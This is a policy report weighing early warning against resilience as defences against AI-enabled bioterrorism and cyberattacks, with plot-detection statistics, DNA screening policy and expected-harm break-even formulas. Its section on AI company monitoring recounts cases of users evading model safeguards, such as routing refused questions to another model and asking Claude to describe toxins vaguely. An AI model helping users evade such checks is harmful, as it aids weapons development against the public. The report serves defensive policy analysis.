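# Resilience and early warning as defences against AI-enabled catastrophic misuse

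## What do early warning and resilience mean, and why compare them?

Early warning and resilience are two ways a society can protect itself against people who use artificial intelligence (AI) to carry out attacks that kill many people or disrupt life on a large scale. An early warning is a sign that someone is preparing an attack, received early enough for the police or others to prevent it. Resilience is the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to an attack. The two have become linked in AI policy because AI may let a small group prepare an attack with fewer accomplices, purchases and messages, and so with fewer signs to notice. If warnings become rarer, societies will have to rely more on resilience.

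### An imagined attack, from plan to recovery

Suppose three people want to start an epidemic. While they have only the intent, one of them may boast to a relative, who may call the police, and that call would be an early warning. To prepare, they need knowledge, equipment and biological material, and most steps bring them into contact with other people. Staff at an AI company may see a run of alarming questions, a supplier may find an order odd, or a fourth person they recruit for expertise may back out and talk. An AI system that supplies the missing expertise could make that recruit unnecessary, which would remove one possible source of warning.

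Prevention happens during these same stages and includes anything that keeps the attackers from going ahead, such as an arrest or a supplier's refusal to ship. Some prevention depends on a warning, since the police cannot arrest people they don't know about. But a supplier that checks every order can block a dangerous one without any warning of the buyer's plan.

After the release, it is too late for early warning. Hardening is the first defence to make a difference, meaning changes that people made in advance so that an attack does less damage. If the owners of offices and schools have installed good air filters, each infected person passes the disease to fewer others, even while nobody knows that an attack has happened. Clean air and respirators are pathogen-agnostic defences, which work without anyone knowing which pathogen, or disease-causing organism, is spreading.

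The disease spreads, and days or weeks later a laboratory that tests wastewater finds genetic material from an unfamiliar pathogen, or a doctor notices several patients with the same strange illness. Noticing an attack after it has begun is called post-release detection. Even if it happens early in the epidemic, it comes too late for the people who are already ill.

Detection triggers the rapid response, which consists of actions to limit the harm once an attack has begun. Health workers isolate patients and trace their contacts, while laboratories look for countermeasures, which are remedies for a specific threat, such as a vaccine or a drug. During recovery, hospitals return to ordinary work and governments restock their supplies. They adapt if they also fix the weaknesses that the attack exposed.

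The same stages fit an attack on a service that depends on computers. In the table the target is a regional electricity company.

| Stage | What happens | Which defence acts |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A group decides to cause a long blackout | Early warning, for example from an informer |
| Preparation | The group looks for a way into the company's computers | Early warning; prevention, for example when an AI developer closes the group's account |
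| Release | The attackers shut down equipment | Hardening, such as control systems that have no link to the internet |
| Spread | Water pumps, phone masts and hospitals lose power | Hardening, such as backup generators; post-release detection |
| Response | Engineers disconnect the affected machines and repair the flawed software | Rapid response; the repair, or patch, is a countermeasure |
| Recovery | Crews restart the grid and rebuild systems from offline copies | Recovery, then adaptation |

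### What makes misuse catastrophic

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, as opposed to an AI system malfunctioning. There is no agreed threshold at which misuse becomes catastrophic. California's SB 53 (2025), which regulates developers of the most capable AI models, sets a fairly low threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident to which a model materially contributes. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack that a model conducts with no meaningful human oversight. This report also covers cyberattacks that people direct with AI as their assistant, which fall outside the law's description of cyberattacks.

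Most of the literature on resilience to deliberate attack focuses on engineered pandemics and cyberattacks on services such as power, water and hospitals. In *Catastrophic AI misuse*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours puts pandemics first because pathogens can spread from person to person, often undetected, and engineered ones could be far more infectious and lethal than natural ones. It judges that even the most damaging cyberattacks would not come close to causing human extinction, though they might give attackers access to other weapons.

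Both cases have become more feasible. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026), which had more than 100 contributors, reported that several developers' tests no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. The contributors thought a major AI-enabled biological attack might be possible "within months or years". They also reported that new AI capabilities had raised the number of flaws people find in some critical software programs by more than 1,000 per cent. They expected such capabilities to spread, partly through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used. These are judgements about what attackers could do, not evidence that anyone is preparing an attack.

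### Where different authors draw the line

Disaster planners used the word "resilience" before it entered AI policy. The United Nations' *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* defines it as the ability "to resist, absorb, accommodate to and recover from" a hazard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses nearly the same list: resist, absorb, recover and adapt. Resisting includes making a shock less likely, so the report counts DNA synthesis screening as resilience. In this screening, companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for a dangerous sequence. The report classes networks that detect an outbreak early under "absorb", and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics under "recover".

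80,000 Hours describes the same DNA checks as screening "at the source", a way of keeping the components of a weapon out of the wrong hands, which is in effect prevention. By contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count screening as resilience. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they list "developing early warning systems" among the measures that build resilience, and in a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they add better screening of orders and the tracking of dangerous materials. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) uses "resilience" much more narrowly, as is common in computer security, to mean keeping essential functions going and recovering, and uses "security" for prevention and protection.

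"Early warning" is just as loose. In *Early warning system*, the United Nations disaster-risk office (UNDRR) defines the term to include forecasting, communication and preparedness, so a flood alert and the evacuation plan behind it form one system. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues apply the phrase to thresholds in the testing of AI models. Such a warning concerns what a model can do and would be triggered even if no attacker existed.

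Each usage suits its purpose, but warning cannot count as part of resilience if the question is whether resilience can replace it. This report therefore separates the two at the moment the attack begins. Early warning and prevention reduce the number of attacks that go ahead, while resilience reduces the damage from those that do. Resilience consists of hardening, post-release detection, rapid response, recovery and the adaptation that follows. DNA synthesis screening counts as prevention, and also as a source of early warning when the company reports a suspicious customer to the authorities.

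Hardening is meant to limit damage, but it can also change the number or kind of attacks. It may deter attackers by making success unlikely, which is called deterrence by denial (deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of retaliation instead). Or it may send them to another target or method, which is called displacement.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

The most detailed scheme for sorting such measures comes from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which describes five steps leading from an AI system to its bad effects. Someone develops a capability; it becomes available to users; someone uses it in a way that could do harm; that use causes an initial harm; and the harm has a wider impact. Much AI safety work acts on the first two steps, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests or by limiting who can use it. Adaptation,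 as the paper defines it, takes as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread, and tries to reduce the harm that follows.

There are still three points at which to intervene. Avoidance measures make the harmful use harder or more costly to attempt. Defence measures lower the chance that an attempt succeeds. Remedies limit the harm after one has succeeded. In one of the paper's worked examples, a terrorist group uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. Avoidance could then mean agreements between countries to track and prosecute such groups, defence could mean using AI to find and patch software flaws, and a remedy could be backup power for hospitals.

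In this report's terms, avoidance covers early warning and prevention, while defence and remedy together make up most of resilience. The categories don't match exactly, because Bernardi and colleagues classify a measure by the point in the chain at which it takes effect. They count a hospital generator as a remedy, whereas this report counts it as hardening because it has to be installed years before it is needed. They also class detecting intruders in a network as avoidance, which makes more sense before an intruder has done any damage than after the power has gone out. Their paper also uses "resilience" differently, to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting by identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked.

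Their case for adaptation rests on the weakness of the alternatives. Training an AI system to a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper. One estimate put the computing cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3 at $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. As more groups become able to build capable models, controlling them all becomes less practical. Safeguards also fail. Users get around them with prompts, people with a copy of a model can remove them cheaply, and some developers never add them. Restrictions that stop a bioterrorist from learning virology may also stop a student.

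None of this establishes that adaptation works. The paper lists measures to help readers think of more, and makes no claim about their merits. Bernardi's companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offers road safety as evidence that societies can adapt. Deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. This precedent is encouraging but has two weaknesses. First, the improvement took decades, whereas a society facing a new AI capability may have only the time between the capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Second, drivers generally don't look for ways to defeat safety measures, as people trying to misuse AI would.

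### How mature and how tested resilience is

Bengio, Clare and colleagues call current efforts "uneven and largely untested". They rate the procedures that organisations follow after a cyberattack as relatively mature, but tools for spotting AI-generated content as still at an early stage. They found little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work in an AI context, and their examples of such measures come from precedents that did not involve AI. Research on disasters, climate and health does suggest that preparation reduces vulnerability and improves recovery, and at least some of that probably applies to AI. But a contact-tracing system that worked in a natural outbreak might not work in one that someone designed or started in several cities at once.

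Measures are also hard to judge separately because they depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. An inspector who looked only at the airports would have rated them resilient.

Measuring the resilience of a whole country is harder still. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, proposed using three sets of indicators: vulnerability, such as reliance on digital services; coping capacity, such as medical stockpiles or the speed at which organisations install patches; and adaptive capacity, such as long-term planning for health emergencies. They tried the method on Australia with public data and found some gaps, for example in stockpiling, but could not say whether Australia was resilient enough,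 because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. They had a detailed international index for biological risks but found none with usable detail for cybersecurity, although response procedures are most mature in that field.

### The question

Some writers would rely mainly on resilience. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety*, long before today's AI systems, that learning from error and recovering is usually better than trying to prevent harm. He allowed that a society should sometimes try to prevent harm on a large scale, and an engineered pandemic seems a strong candidate for that exception. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience to restrictions on access to AI, arguing that restrictions rely on a single chokepoint and fail all at once. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, is more cautious and argues that preparing society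 for misuse must "reinforce, not replace" the governance of AI.

A society can in principle have both early warning and resilience, but money, time and attention are finite, and *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* notes a trade-off between investing in prevention and investing in recovery. The choice becomes more pressing when warning is lost. If the authorities foresee fewer attacks, they will stop fewer, and other things being equal more will go ahead. The question is then whether a society can reduce the consequences of each attack enough to make up the difference.

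## Are AI-enabled attacks becoming harder to detect in advance?

Police and intelligence agencies mostly learn of terrorist plots through other people, such as a relative who calls them, an informant whom a plotter unknowingly tries to recruit, or an officer who finds an attack plan while investigating a different crime. AI could make some of these encounters rarer, but no study appears to have measured a fall in the share of plots that the authorities discover in time. The argument that attacks are becoming harder to detect rests on older evidence about how plots are discovered and on reasoning about which warning signs AI could remove.

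### How plots have come to light

The most useful count comes from *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011), which reviewed public records of 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. All the plotters meant to cause casualties or catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. The plotters carried out 18 of the plots, and the authorities stopped the other 68, about 80 per cent. For each foiled plot, the researchers looked for the first clue that gave the authorities reason to suspect an attack.

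| First clue | Foiled plots |
|---|---|
| Links to known terrorists, or earlier terrorist activity | 17 |
| A member of the public reported a specific plot | 12 |
| A plotter approached an undercover agent or informant | 12 |
| Police were investigating another crime | 12 |
| Someone reported suspicious activity | 10 |
| A plotter looked for partners online | 3 |
| A plotter threatened the target directly | 2 |

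Law enforcement officers supplied the first clue in 35 cases, the public in 20, and intelligence work, including intercepted messages, in 13. The first clue was never a report of stockpiled weapons or materials. Stockpiles mattered later, when officers followed up a clue with a search and found enough to justify a full investigation. Only three full investigations began because analysts had linked separate pieces of information. Dahl (2011) likewise concluded in *The Plots that Failed* that agencies usually stop attacks by getting precise information about a particular plot through domestic police and security work, and seldom by piecing together faint clues. The two studies probably share many cases, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

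Authorities have fewer chances to intervene against lone attackers. Nearly 30 per cent of the 35 plots by individuals were carried out, compared with 16 per cent of plots by groups. Yet people who act alone often give a third party some indication of their extreme views or intention to act, which researchers call leakage (RUSI, 2016). Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied 119 people who had carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism. In 79 per cent of cases, other people knew of the person's commitment to an extremist ideology, and in 64 per cent, family or friends knew of the specific intent. Visible changes in behaviour were less common. RUSI, a London defence and security think tank, found them in 34 per cent of the lone actors it studied, including 50 per cent of religiously inspired attackers and 15 per cent of right-wing ones.

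Most of these figures come from open sources, which leave out plots that agencies stopped in secret and plots that people quietly gave up. *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?* (2022) used non-public data on British cases and also found that the vast majority of lone actors had shown signs of a grievance and of growing intent before their attack or arrest. But signs that researchers can reconstruct afterwards only serve as a warning if somebody recognises them at the time and tells the police.

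The 80 per cent success rate also depends on what counts as a plot. Strom and colleagues left out more than 135 smaller attacks on property by animal-rights and environmental groups, none of which the authorities had foiled. Only seven of the 86 plots involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the figures mostly cover bombings, shootings and assassinations.

### Which signs AI could remove

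Recruitment is the warning sign that AI threatens most directly. In 15 of the 68 foiled plots, the plotters gave themselves away by looking for help or company, 12 times from an undercover agent or informant and three times online. There is now evidence that AI can stand in for skilled colleagues. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers while developing guided rockets. The group had one copy of the model write code, another do research and a third review the code. Anthropic also found individual hackers attacking many victims in campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

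However, plotters who approach an informant often want something other than expertise. In the typical case Strom and colleagues describe, a man asks a supposed fellow extremist to help him get explosives, which an AI model can't supply. As a rough guide to the possible effect, if every group plot became as hard to stop as a lone one, the share of group plots reaching execution would rise from 16 to nearly 30 per cent. That may overstate the effect on complex attacks, because a lone gunman needs little preparation, while someone trying to start an epidemic needs a great deal, with or without accomplices.

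AI can also replace the people whom a plotter would otherwise ask for advice. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the think tank CSIS, Indian investigators allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making a weapon. Online videos had made human advisers less necessary before chatbots existed, so AI continues an older trend. Some plotters may also reveal their plans to AI instead of to a friend who might call the police. Jaswant Singh Chail told an AI companion about his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II before officers arrested him with a crossbow at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021.

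Failed trials are risky for plotters because experiments expose them to surveillance and infiltration, which CSIS gives as one reason terrorist groups seldom innovate. An AI system that can find the fault in a procedure might reduce the number of trials needed, though not to zero. The group in Yemen test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. In biology the remaining obstacles are larger, and good advice does not entirely remove any of those CSIS lists: hands-on skill, laboratories, materials and the unpredictability of living things.

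A plotter still has to get materials and equipment, but purchases and stockpiles were never the first clue in the 68 foiled plots. They helped investigators confirm a suspicion that had come from somewhere else, often from a person. If AI removes that person from the plot, investigators may have no reason to look at the purchases. Anthropic had the same difficulty when it investigated a buyer of military and civilian goods in Russia, whose requests for quotations and suppliers each looked mundane.

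Attackers may also still reveal their intent. Much of this leakage has little to do with needing help, so an angry person with a capable AI model may tell his family as much as he would have without one. A disciplined plotter may tell no one, and studies of known lone attackers can't show how common such people are. AI also has no obvious effect on detection through investigations of other crimes, which is how police found 12 plots. It might even produce more clues of this kind, since CSIS expects terrorists to use AI for fraud.

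AI probably removes more of the warning signs of cyberattacks than of physical attacks, because cyberattacks need no pathogens or explosives and AI can do much of the skilled work. Cyberattacks also leave less time to act on a warning. In one intrusion that Anthropic investigated, hackers went from a stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

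### What AI companies can see

A plotter who asks a commercial AI service for help creates a record that would not otherwise exist. According to Anthropic's page *Threat Intelligence*, automated tools, staff and outside partners flag worrying activity. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, where they can, who the user is, and the company bans the accounts and shares some findings with governments and other companies. The automated tools include classifiers, programs that check exchanges with the model and block those in restricted areas.

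The September report includes five cases of possible biological misuse. Anthropic knew of no private company that had previously published such evidence about its own platform.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to do gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus at a military institute. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's operators used a service that keeps no record of conversations, and they sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities and other AI companies, but the operators were back within days.

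In the second case, a researcher planning work on adapting bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest ones, which gave mostly clerical help. In the third, a customer of an account reseller had Claude draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. No classifier stopped it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins with possible medical uses, and the work went ahead largely unhindered. In one of them, the researcher told Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports.

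These were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation of the cases. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the findings "chilling" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. In Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, called the situation "incredibly nuanced", because vaccine research can look much like weapons research.

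Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. McPhillips's CNN article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, described all of them as potentially concerning, but Anthropic wrote that most were ordinary civilian science.

The cases show that a company can learn things about a research programme that governments might not know. They are weaker evidence that a company could detect a small group planning an attack. Most of the researchers had some connection to a state, and they stood out partly because they were breaking Anthropic's rules on where people may use Claude. A would-be attacker in a permitted country, asking harmless-looking questions from an ordinary account, would give investigators fewer signs to notice. Anthropic regards open declarations of malice as a sign of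 a less sophisticated user. It argues that classifiers alone cannot separate good uses from bad in advanced biology, and that companies will have to verify who their users are and keep some record of what they do.

None of this works for open-weight models, because the developer doesn't see users' questions and has no accounts to ban. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models available for download on one website, Hugging Face, on 26 May 2026. Most are probably no use for a serious attack, but CSIS thinks the newest are not far behind those of the large companies. Some of the people Anthropic investigated had already prepared to work without Claude. The group in Yemen had built simulation software that works offline, and a military researcher in China was running a model on an internal network alongside Claude.

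A careful plotter therefore has to choose between a stronger model that a company monitors and a weaker, unmonitored one. Monitoring is useful even if it only pushes plotters towards the weaker model, but then it gives no warning.

### DNA screening

A plotter who wants to use a pathogen must obtain biological material, so much of the hope of detecting such plotters rests on the companies that sell synthetic DNA. A company that screens thoroughly compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. The police learn of a suspicious buyer only if the company reports one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) describes controls on DNA synthesis and exports as the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch. It adds that regulators lack the awareness and enforcement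 capacity to keep up as the technical barriers fall.

AI can make screening harder by redesigning a dangerous protein so that the DNA coding for it no longer closely resembles anything on the list. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, took four screening programs that their makers had recently updated to cope with this and tested them on redesigned sequences cut into short fragments. Two of the programs reliably recognised fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), and the other two improved after further upgrades. Horvitz still called for new approaches because the design tools keep changing. One candidate is a watermark, a hidden mark that an AI design tool would leave in the proteins it produces, though this helps only if the designer uses a tool that adds one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes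 a working prototype from Google DeepMind.

The larger gaps are in who has to screen. In the United States, screening was voluntary until 5 November 2026, when the government published a national policy. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of reporting in *Science*, federally funded scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers' identity and screen their orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days.

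Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but pointed out that it doesn't cover people without federal money and applies only to sequences of at least 50 base pairs, and he thought a buyer might get round it by splitting up an order. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies only in the United States, leaves out benchtop machines that laboratories already own, and doesn't address ways of altering a pathogen without made-to-order DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency in charge, would get enough money to do the job. Gronvall considered screening necessary but also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which is in effect an argument for resilience.

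NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that only Congress can extend the screening duty beyond federal grantees. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January, and it went to committee. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains.

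The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) reports in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that many leading American firms already follow such standards voluntarily. It also notes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

Screening coverage still falls short of what specialists want. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a post by the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, lists four goals for 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers should still be able to get genetic material cheaply and easily. It should also be unclear which companies might let an order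 through, because even at those levels of screening a persistent buyer could look for a supplier that doesn't check.

### Reasons for doubt

Some terrorism researchers think the danger is overstated. CSIS argues that terrorist groups are conservative about technology because failure can destroy them. Guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of attacks in the past decade, and they remain cheap and dependable. CSIS therefore expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, and to matter more for propaganda, recruitment and fraud than for spectacular attacks. Most terrorist groups have also shown little interest in mass-casualty biological weapons, partly because an epidemic would kill their own supporters. The outcome of earlier warnings gives this view some support. President Obama warned in 2009 that al-Qaeda wanted to launch cyberattacks, but nobody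 has yet confidently attributed a destructive one to a terrorist organisation.

These are good reasons to think that few groups will attempt a catastrophic attack, but they have less bearing on whether anyone would notice the few that did. CSIS itself makes an exception for cults and for "nihilistic" individuals who want mass death and have no supporters to lose. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sought biological weapons, had numerous scientists and engineers among its members. A successor with a capable AI system might need fewer of them, and so would have fewer members who could reveal its plans. The sceptical view also fits cyberattacks less well than biological attacks, since individuals are already using AI to do what used to take a team of hackers. However, most of the hackers in Anthropic's cases wanted money or secrets and were not trying to disrupt a whole society.

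Another objection is that AI also helps investigators. CSIS describes systems that can pick out unusual purchases, transcribe and translate phone calls, and connect scattered records. But false alarms are a problem. Suppose that 50 people in a country of 50 million are planning an attack, and that a system flags 99 per cent of plotters and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag nearly all the plotters, but also about 50,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand would be a plotter. (These numbers are invented, and real systems are unlikely to be this accurate.) Investigating everyone flagged would be a huge intrusion, and the police might still miss the plotters among them.

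AI looks more promising for sorting tips that people have already sent in. Strom and colleagues found early clues to seven of the 18 attacks that went ahead. In four of those seven cases, including the attacks of 11 September 2001, the authorities had not fully pursued or shared the clues. In interviews with 20 police officers, analysts and other officials, the researchers heard that local agencies tended to pass on anything faintly suspicious and had no regular method for ranking it. A system that ranked the best tips first could prevent some attacks without any new surveillance, but only where someone had sent in a tip.

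### Measuring a loss of warning

We have reasonable evidence about how police found plots in the past, and a growing record of what people do with AI. The claim that AI lowers the rate of detection is an inference from the two. Nobody seems to have repeated the count of first clues for plots in which attackers used AI, and the American figures end in 2009.

Even with a careful count, researchers would be slow to detect a change. Strom and colleagues found about eight plots a year. If the share foiled by the authorities fell from 80 to 70 per cent, there would be 50 per cent more attacks. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall with a standard statistical test, researchers would need about 290 plots from before the change and 290 from after it, or nearly 40 years of data on each side. For a fall from 80 to 40 per cent, they would need only a little over 20 plots on each side,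 or about three years of data. For biological attacks, even a fall that large could go unmeasured for decades, because the American data contain only seven plots in 11 years involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons of any kind.

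## How much resilience would make up for a given loss of warning?

Nobody has measured how far warning has weakened, but four quantities are enough to calculate how much resilience would offset a loss of any given size. The numbers below are illustrative unless credited to a named source.

### A formula for expected harm

Expected harm is the average harm per year over many imagined repetitions of the same year:

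Expected harm = N × (1 − w) × s × h

- N is the number of attempts, meaning plots in which someone begins to prepare an attack.
- w is the chance that the authorities stop a plot because of an early warning, so 1 − w is the share of plots that get past them.
- s is the chance that an unstopped attack succeeds. It may fail because the attackers make mistakes, a supplier refuses their order or hardening defeats them.
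- h is the harm per success, in deaths or in money. Hardening, post-release detection, rapid response and recovery all reduce it.

Suppose there are ten plots a year. The authorities stop 80 per cent of them, half of the rest succeed, and each success kills 100 people. Expected harm is then 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 100, or 100 deaths a year.

Risk analysts already use formulas like this for AI misuse. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply attempts, the chance of success and harm per success to compare the safety thresholds of different AI companies. They filled in the formula for cyberattacks with values they describe as illustrative, but found the evidence on biological attacks too thin to support a threshold. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) split attempts into the number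 of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker.

Neither formula has a separate term for warning. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does include the share of capable people who would be caught or stopped. Its model estimates the yearly chance that an individual or very small group starts an epidemic. In one scenario, AI gives another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates the ability to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. The estimate then rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and gave similar median estimates, rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. Righetti used the same shares of people caught or stopped with and without AI, so the increase comes from more people being able and willing to attack. Any loss of warning would increase the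 risk further.

### The break-even rule

Now suppose that the chance of being stopped falls from w to v and nothing else changes. For expected harm to stay the same, the new harm per success, h′, must satisfy

N × (1 − v) × s × h′ = N × (1 − w) × s × h

N and s cancel, which leaves

h′ = h × (1 − w) / (1 − v)

If the authorities used to stop 80 per cent of plots and now stop 50 per cent, the share that gets past them rises from 20 to 50 per cent. That means 2.5 times as many unstopped attacks, so to keep total harm the same, resilience must reduce the harm from each one to 40 per cent of what it was before.

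| Share of plots stopped | Unstopped attacks multiply by | Required cut in harm per success |
|---|---|---|
| From 80% to 70% | 1.5 | 33% |
| From 80% to 50% | 2.5 | 60% |
| From 90% to 50% | 5 | 80% |
| From 99% to 50% | 50 | 98% |
| From 80% to 0% | 5 | 80% |

Societies with the best warning have the most to lose if it weakens. If a country that stopped 99 per cent of plots and a country that stopped 80 per cent both fall to 50 per cent, and the number of plots stays the same, the first will face 50 times as many unstopped attacks as before and the second 2.5 times as many.

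Under this rule, the required cut is largest if warning disappears completely. It then equals w, the share of plots that the authorities used to stop, which would be about 80 per cent for the American plots that Strom and colleagues counted. If group plots only became as hard to stop as lone ones, with nearly 30 per cent carried out instead of 16, the required cut would be a little under half.

Because the formula multiplies s by h, a society can also break even by lowering s, which means making attacks fail more often, or by lowering both. Reducing both by 37 per cent has the same effect as reducing either one by 60 per cent.

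### What an earlier response is worth

For a threat that spreads, much of the harm depends on how soon the response begins. If cases double every five days, they grow 16-fold in 20 days. Starting the response 20 days sooner could therefore mean starting it at 100 cases instead of 1,600.

We can express the break-even rule in days. If cases double every five days and total harm is proportional to the number of cases when the response starts, a society can offset 2.5 times as many attacks by responding 6.6 days sooner, and five times as many by responding 11.6 days sooner. If cases double every ten days, it needs to respond 13.2 and 23.2 days sooner instead.

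On these numbers, a little resilience seems enough to make up for lost warning, but they rest on a strong assumption, which holds if the response stops the growth at once and the disease still has many people left to infect. A response that only slows the spread will save less. On the other hand, health workers may be able to trace the contacts of 100 people but not of 1,600, which would make an early start worth more than the calculation suggests.

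Hardening can reduce the number of cases a response faces by as much as starting earlier would. Suppose the response begins on day 40. If cases double every five days, they will have doubled eight times by then. If cleaner indoor air stretched the doubling time to ten days, they would have doubled only four times, and there would be one-sixteenth as many cases. Without the cleaner air, the response would have to begin on day 20 to face so few.

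The calculation so far has treated warning only as a way to stop plots, but warning can also reduce the harm from attacks that go ahead. A tip that arrives too late for an arrest may still let laboratories know what to test for and give hospitals time to hand out respirators. In the example of ten plots a year, suppose that every unstopped attack succeeds and kills 1,600 people, or 100 if the response starts 20 days sooner. The authorities stop eight plots and receive a late tip about one of the other two, which brings the response to it forward by 20 days. The two attacks kill 1,700 people. If the authorities later stop only five plots and receive no late tips, the other five attacks kill 8,000. Deaths rise by a factor of 4.7, while unstopped attacks rise by a factor of only 2.5. To break even, resilience would therefore have to cut deaths per attack by 79 per cent, rather than the 60 per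 cent implied by the number of attacks alone.

In this respect warning and resilience are complements, because each makes the other more valuable. A late tip, for example, does little for a country with no respirators to hand out. But warning and resilience are also partly substitutes, because stopping a plot prevents s × h of harm on average. Once a country has cut the harm from each successful attack by 60 per cent, each plot it stops prevents 60 per cent less harm.

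Detection after an attack has begun can also change how best to spend money. *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn, 2025) models a defender who divides a fixed budget between making computers harder to break into and cleaning up compromised ones. Imperfect sensors indicate which computers are compromised. As the sensors improve, the defender wastes less on cleaning healthy machines, and the best plan moves money from clean-up to hardening. The sensors also reduce costs by the largest percentage when attackers have a low chance of success. In this model, at least, detection and hardening work best together. However, the model fixes the attackers' effort, so they never respond to the defender.

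### Dividing effort between layers of defence

The break-even rule says how much resilience would offset a loss of warning, but not whether resilience is the best thing to buy. The best-known model for that choice comes from Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. They describe three layers of defence, which they call prevention, response and resilience. For a given risk, the probability of extinction is

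p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. Early warning belongs to the first layer. Their "resilience" means only humanity's ability to survive and recover from a global catastrophe, so resilience in the broader sense used here covers both their second and third layers.

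The formula multiplies three probabilities together, so halving any one of them halves p. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which probability is easiest to halve, and how many times, instead of comparing absolute changes. If c is 10 per cent and g is 50 per cent, cutting c by five percentage points halves the risk of extinction, while cutting g by the same amount reduces it by only a tenth.

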